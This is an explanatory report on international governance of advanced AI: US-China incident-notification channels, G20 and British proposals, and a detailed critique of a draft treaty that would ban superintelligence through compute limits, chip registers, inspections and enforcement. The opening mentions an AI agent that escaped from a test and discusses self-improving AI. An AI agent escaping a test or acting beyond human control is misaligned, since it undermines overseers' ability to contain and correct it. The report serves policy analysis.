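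An AI agent that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did, could cause similar confusion. A quick message could identify the agent and include instructions for blocking it and a promise to share records of what it had done.

But Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other. This limits what either side can infer when the other reports nothing. Suppose that one in five intrusions by American AI is a deliberate attack and that, under a clear duty to report, Washington reports 90 per cent of accidents and passes off 10 per cent of attacks as accidents. If Beijing hears nothing about an intrusion, the chance that it was an attack rises from 20 to 69 per cent. If only the share of accidents reported fell, to 20 per cent, because there were no agreed triggers, the chance would rise to just 22 per cent.

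In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. That promise is a precedent for an AI rule with a clear trigger. Such a rule might require a government to give notice within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory has entered a network in the other country without permission.

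Governments would also have to hear about incidents in time. California's 15-day deadline for most reports would be too slow, and the reports go to a state office, not the federal government. Communication channels between governments also work only if someone answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

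### What other governments have proposed

Leaders outside the two powers have asked for more in the non-binding "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which seeks global oversight of such models. But most of the developers an overseer would need to inspect are in the two powers, whose leaders did not sign. The call's supporters can apply pressure, and some could offer or refuse access to their markets, but they cannot directly restrain those developers.

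The G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, has so far moved in the other direction. Its ministers ended a two-day meeting in North Carolina in early September with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, reports that all members, including China and Russia, backed the American "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines that ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Washington had planned to press for this before the leaders' summit in Miami, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). A capability ban would be hard to run without some new body to count chips or inspect data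 centres.

The leaders were due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles at their summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, the summit had produced nothing on AI, and its most likely result was support for lighter regulation.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a different outcome. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

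- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham called for a "line in the sand", but the guardrails do not define one. A company with self-improving AI could claim to meet the first guardrail if it believed it could still switch the AI off. The second and third would help with detection only if the experts could report to other governments as well as the developer's own. The guardrails include no penalty, and because the G20 normally acts by consensus, Washington or Beijing could remove anything it disliked.

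Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and the Prime Minister's Office has offered its expertise to other countries. One practical advantage of the plan is that governments could adopt common tests without creating a regulator, which would be compatible with the Carolina Principles. A ban would need shared tests, though the tests alone would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

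### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The fullest draft of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It has 15 articles, with commentary and precedents.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the drafters rely on compute. Any unauthorised training above the agreed limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limits come in steps, which partly meets Liu Chong's objection to a single fixed line:

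- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden, apart from special exemptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that already existed when the agreement began, further training above 10²³ FLOP is forbidden.

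Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Chip factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track production, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily join as a state, might declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear materials.

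The table shows how long different clusters would need to reach each limit, calculated from the drafters' assumptions about chip speed.

| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days |

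The cluster limit in the first row leaves a gap. The drafters chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take an impractical two years to train a forbidden new model. But the same unmonitored cluster could reach the limit for modifying an existing model in ten weeks. Anyone with $500,000 worth of chips could modify an old open-weight model about as much as the treaty allows, or a little more, without inspectors knowing. The drafters suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double the time needed.

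The draft also restricts research. Members would forbid or closely monitor work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, cuts the compute needed to train it or produces better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. The drafters consider these restrictions unavoidable, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually weaken the compute limits. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within three years to block equally capable models.

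The draft's main weakness as a ban on self-improving AI may be that it lets existing models keep running on monitored chips. The drafters admit that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. They thought this was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to such research. METR's finding about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress makes that assumption doubtful. Inspectors might now have to examine what models do as well as how developers train them.

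### Who decides, and how states would join

The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. For example, a country that thought it was winning could veto a stricter limit. A technical body would run the inspections. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

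Other states would have little say over the rules, but those that joined could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Sellers could be expected to refuse chips to any state that didn't join.

The drafters do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a possible path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI.
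2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under joint safeguards.

The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the United States and China have not completed the first. They have made no joint promise about AI attacks on infrastructure, and no details of Trump's guardrails have been published. Such a promise might be a good next step, since both sides would gain from it and neither would have to slow its research. But it would be hard to verify, because attackers can hide where a cyberattack came from.

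The treaty text allows 120 days to collect chips from all clusters above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. In two years, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could complete six forbidden runs.

### The price of the agreement

The drafters acknowledge that the world would give up beneficial AI, perhaps for decades, and that the United States would lose its lead. They also accept that inspections might leak secrets and that companies and financial markets would suffer. Governments would gain powers to monitor data centres and researchers that they could turn against their own citizens, although the drafters think a private company in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

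The draft treaty would keep AI chips and the factories that make them so that present AI services can continue. This adds a further risk, because a country that broke the treaty could move much faster than if governments had destroyed both. Rebuilding them might take ten years or more. The treaty would also work poorly against new kinds of AI that need little compute.

Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a disaster is. The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify accepting them. A government that puts the danger at a small fraction of 1 per cent would probably refuse. A government that shared the drafters' fear might also refuse if it expected a few years of caution to be enough. In mid-2025, the drafters saw no political will for the agreement.

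### If a member trains in secret

If China or the United States hid 1,000 H100 chips and started a forbidden training run, the run would cross the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. The same chips would take almost three years to complete a run the size of the earlier training example. The low limit therefore gives the others time to find a serious project even if they don't notice when it crosses the limit.

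Under the dispute clause, the suspect has five days to explain itself. Its rival can then ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But if the suspect is one of the two leading members, approval requires its own vote. The suspect must also accept the inspectors by name. The idea of challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The AI draft reverses that rule by requiring a vote to start the inspection. Removing the suspect's vote would be a simple fix, and the draft's limit of 20 inspections per country a year would still prevent harassment.

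If the suspect refused, its rival would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, and Article XII. That article lets any member with credible evidence take "protective actions", from cyberattacks on the project to military strikes on data centres. Members should normally try sanctions first, but they do not need the council's permission to act. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the attacker could veto any finding against itself.

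This threat is credible against a small member that neither the United States nor China protects. Between those two countries, it amounts to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction under a treaty, and a government might still overlook a modest breach to avoid a war. The drafters mention remote switches that could turn off chips at declared sites. Using them would be a much milder response, but the council would control them, and they would not reach hidden chips.

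### If an outsider gets enough chips

The draft is meant to keep AI chips and the machines that make them out of countries that have not joined. A joint American and Chinese embargo would be far stronger than the present American one, because a buyer refused by one country could not turn to the other. Some smuggling would still occur at first. The drafters estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, at least ten times as many as the earlier training example needed.

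If the embargo failed, Article XII would let members use sanctions and then force against outsiders as well as members. The legal basis for acting against outsiders is weak, because a treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not accepted it. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers self-defence after an armed attack, and few lawyers would count training a model as one. Members, unlike outsiders, promise not to retaliate against each other's protective actions.

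In practice, whether the treaty could constrain a state outside it would depend on the state. Few small countries could resist if the two strongest powers cut off their chips and threatened their data centres. The drafters cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. Russia, India or another nuclear-armed state would be much harder to threaten. So would a close ally of Washington or Beijing, just as Syria was under Russia's protection. The treaty would therefore need the other nuclear powers as early members, and they could demand major concessions for joining.

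### If a leader decides the danger has passed

A third problem could arise without any cheating. Suppose that after five years American scientists conclude that they can build superintelligence safely, and China disagrees. The draft gives examples of what might justify lifting the ban, such as several years of success in alignment research, but it leaves open the exact conditions and who would judge whether they had been met. Any change needs China's consent. China might withhold it because it sees a real danger, or because it is behind and benefits from a freeze.

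The United States could then leave. Article XV has the same grounds for withdrawal as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment while the other members watched. If it began dangerous work afterwards, it would face the same protective actions as any other state outside the treaty.

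That clause would be strong only if the departing state obeyed it, and a government leaving to build a banned system would have every reason to keep the chips it needs. The other states could take them only by force, and China would be more likely to restart its own programme than to try that. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, which was far weaker than either leading state.

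They mention three stronger arrangements but leave them out of the text to keep the deterrents minimal. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, chips could need regular approval from several members to keep working, or members could keep important equipment in third countries. All three would work without the departing state's cooperation, so they are better answers to withdrawal than Article XV. But they would also let a rival damage a country's economy during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and the approval system would need hardware more secure than today's chips.
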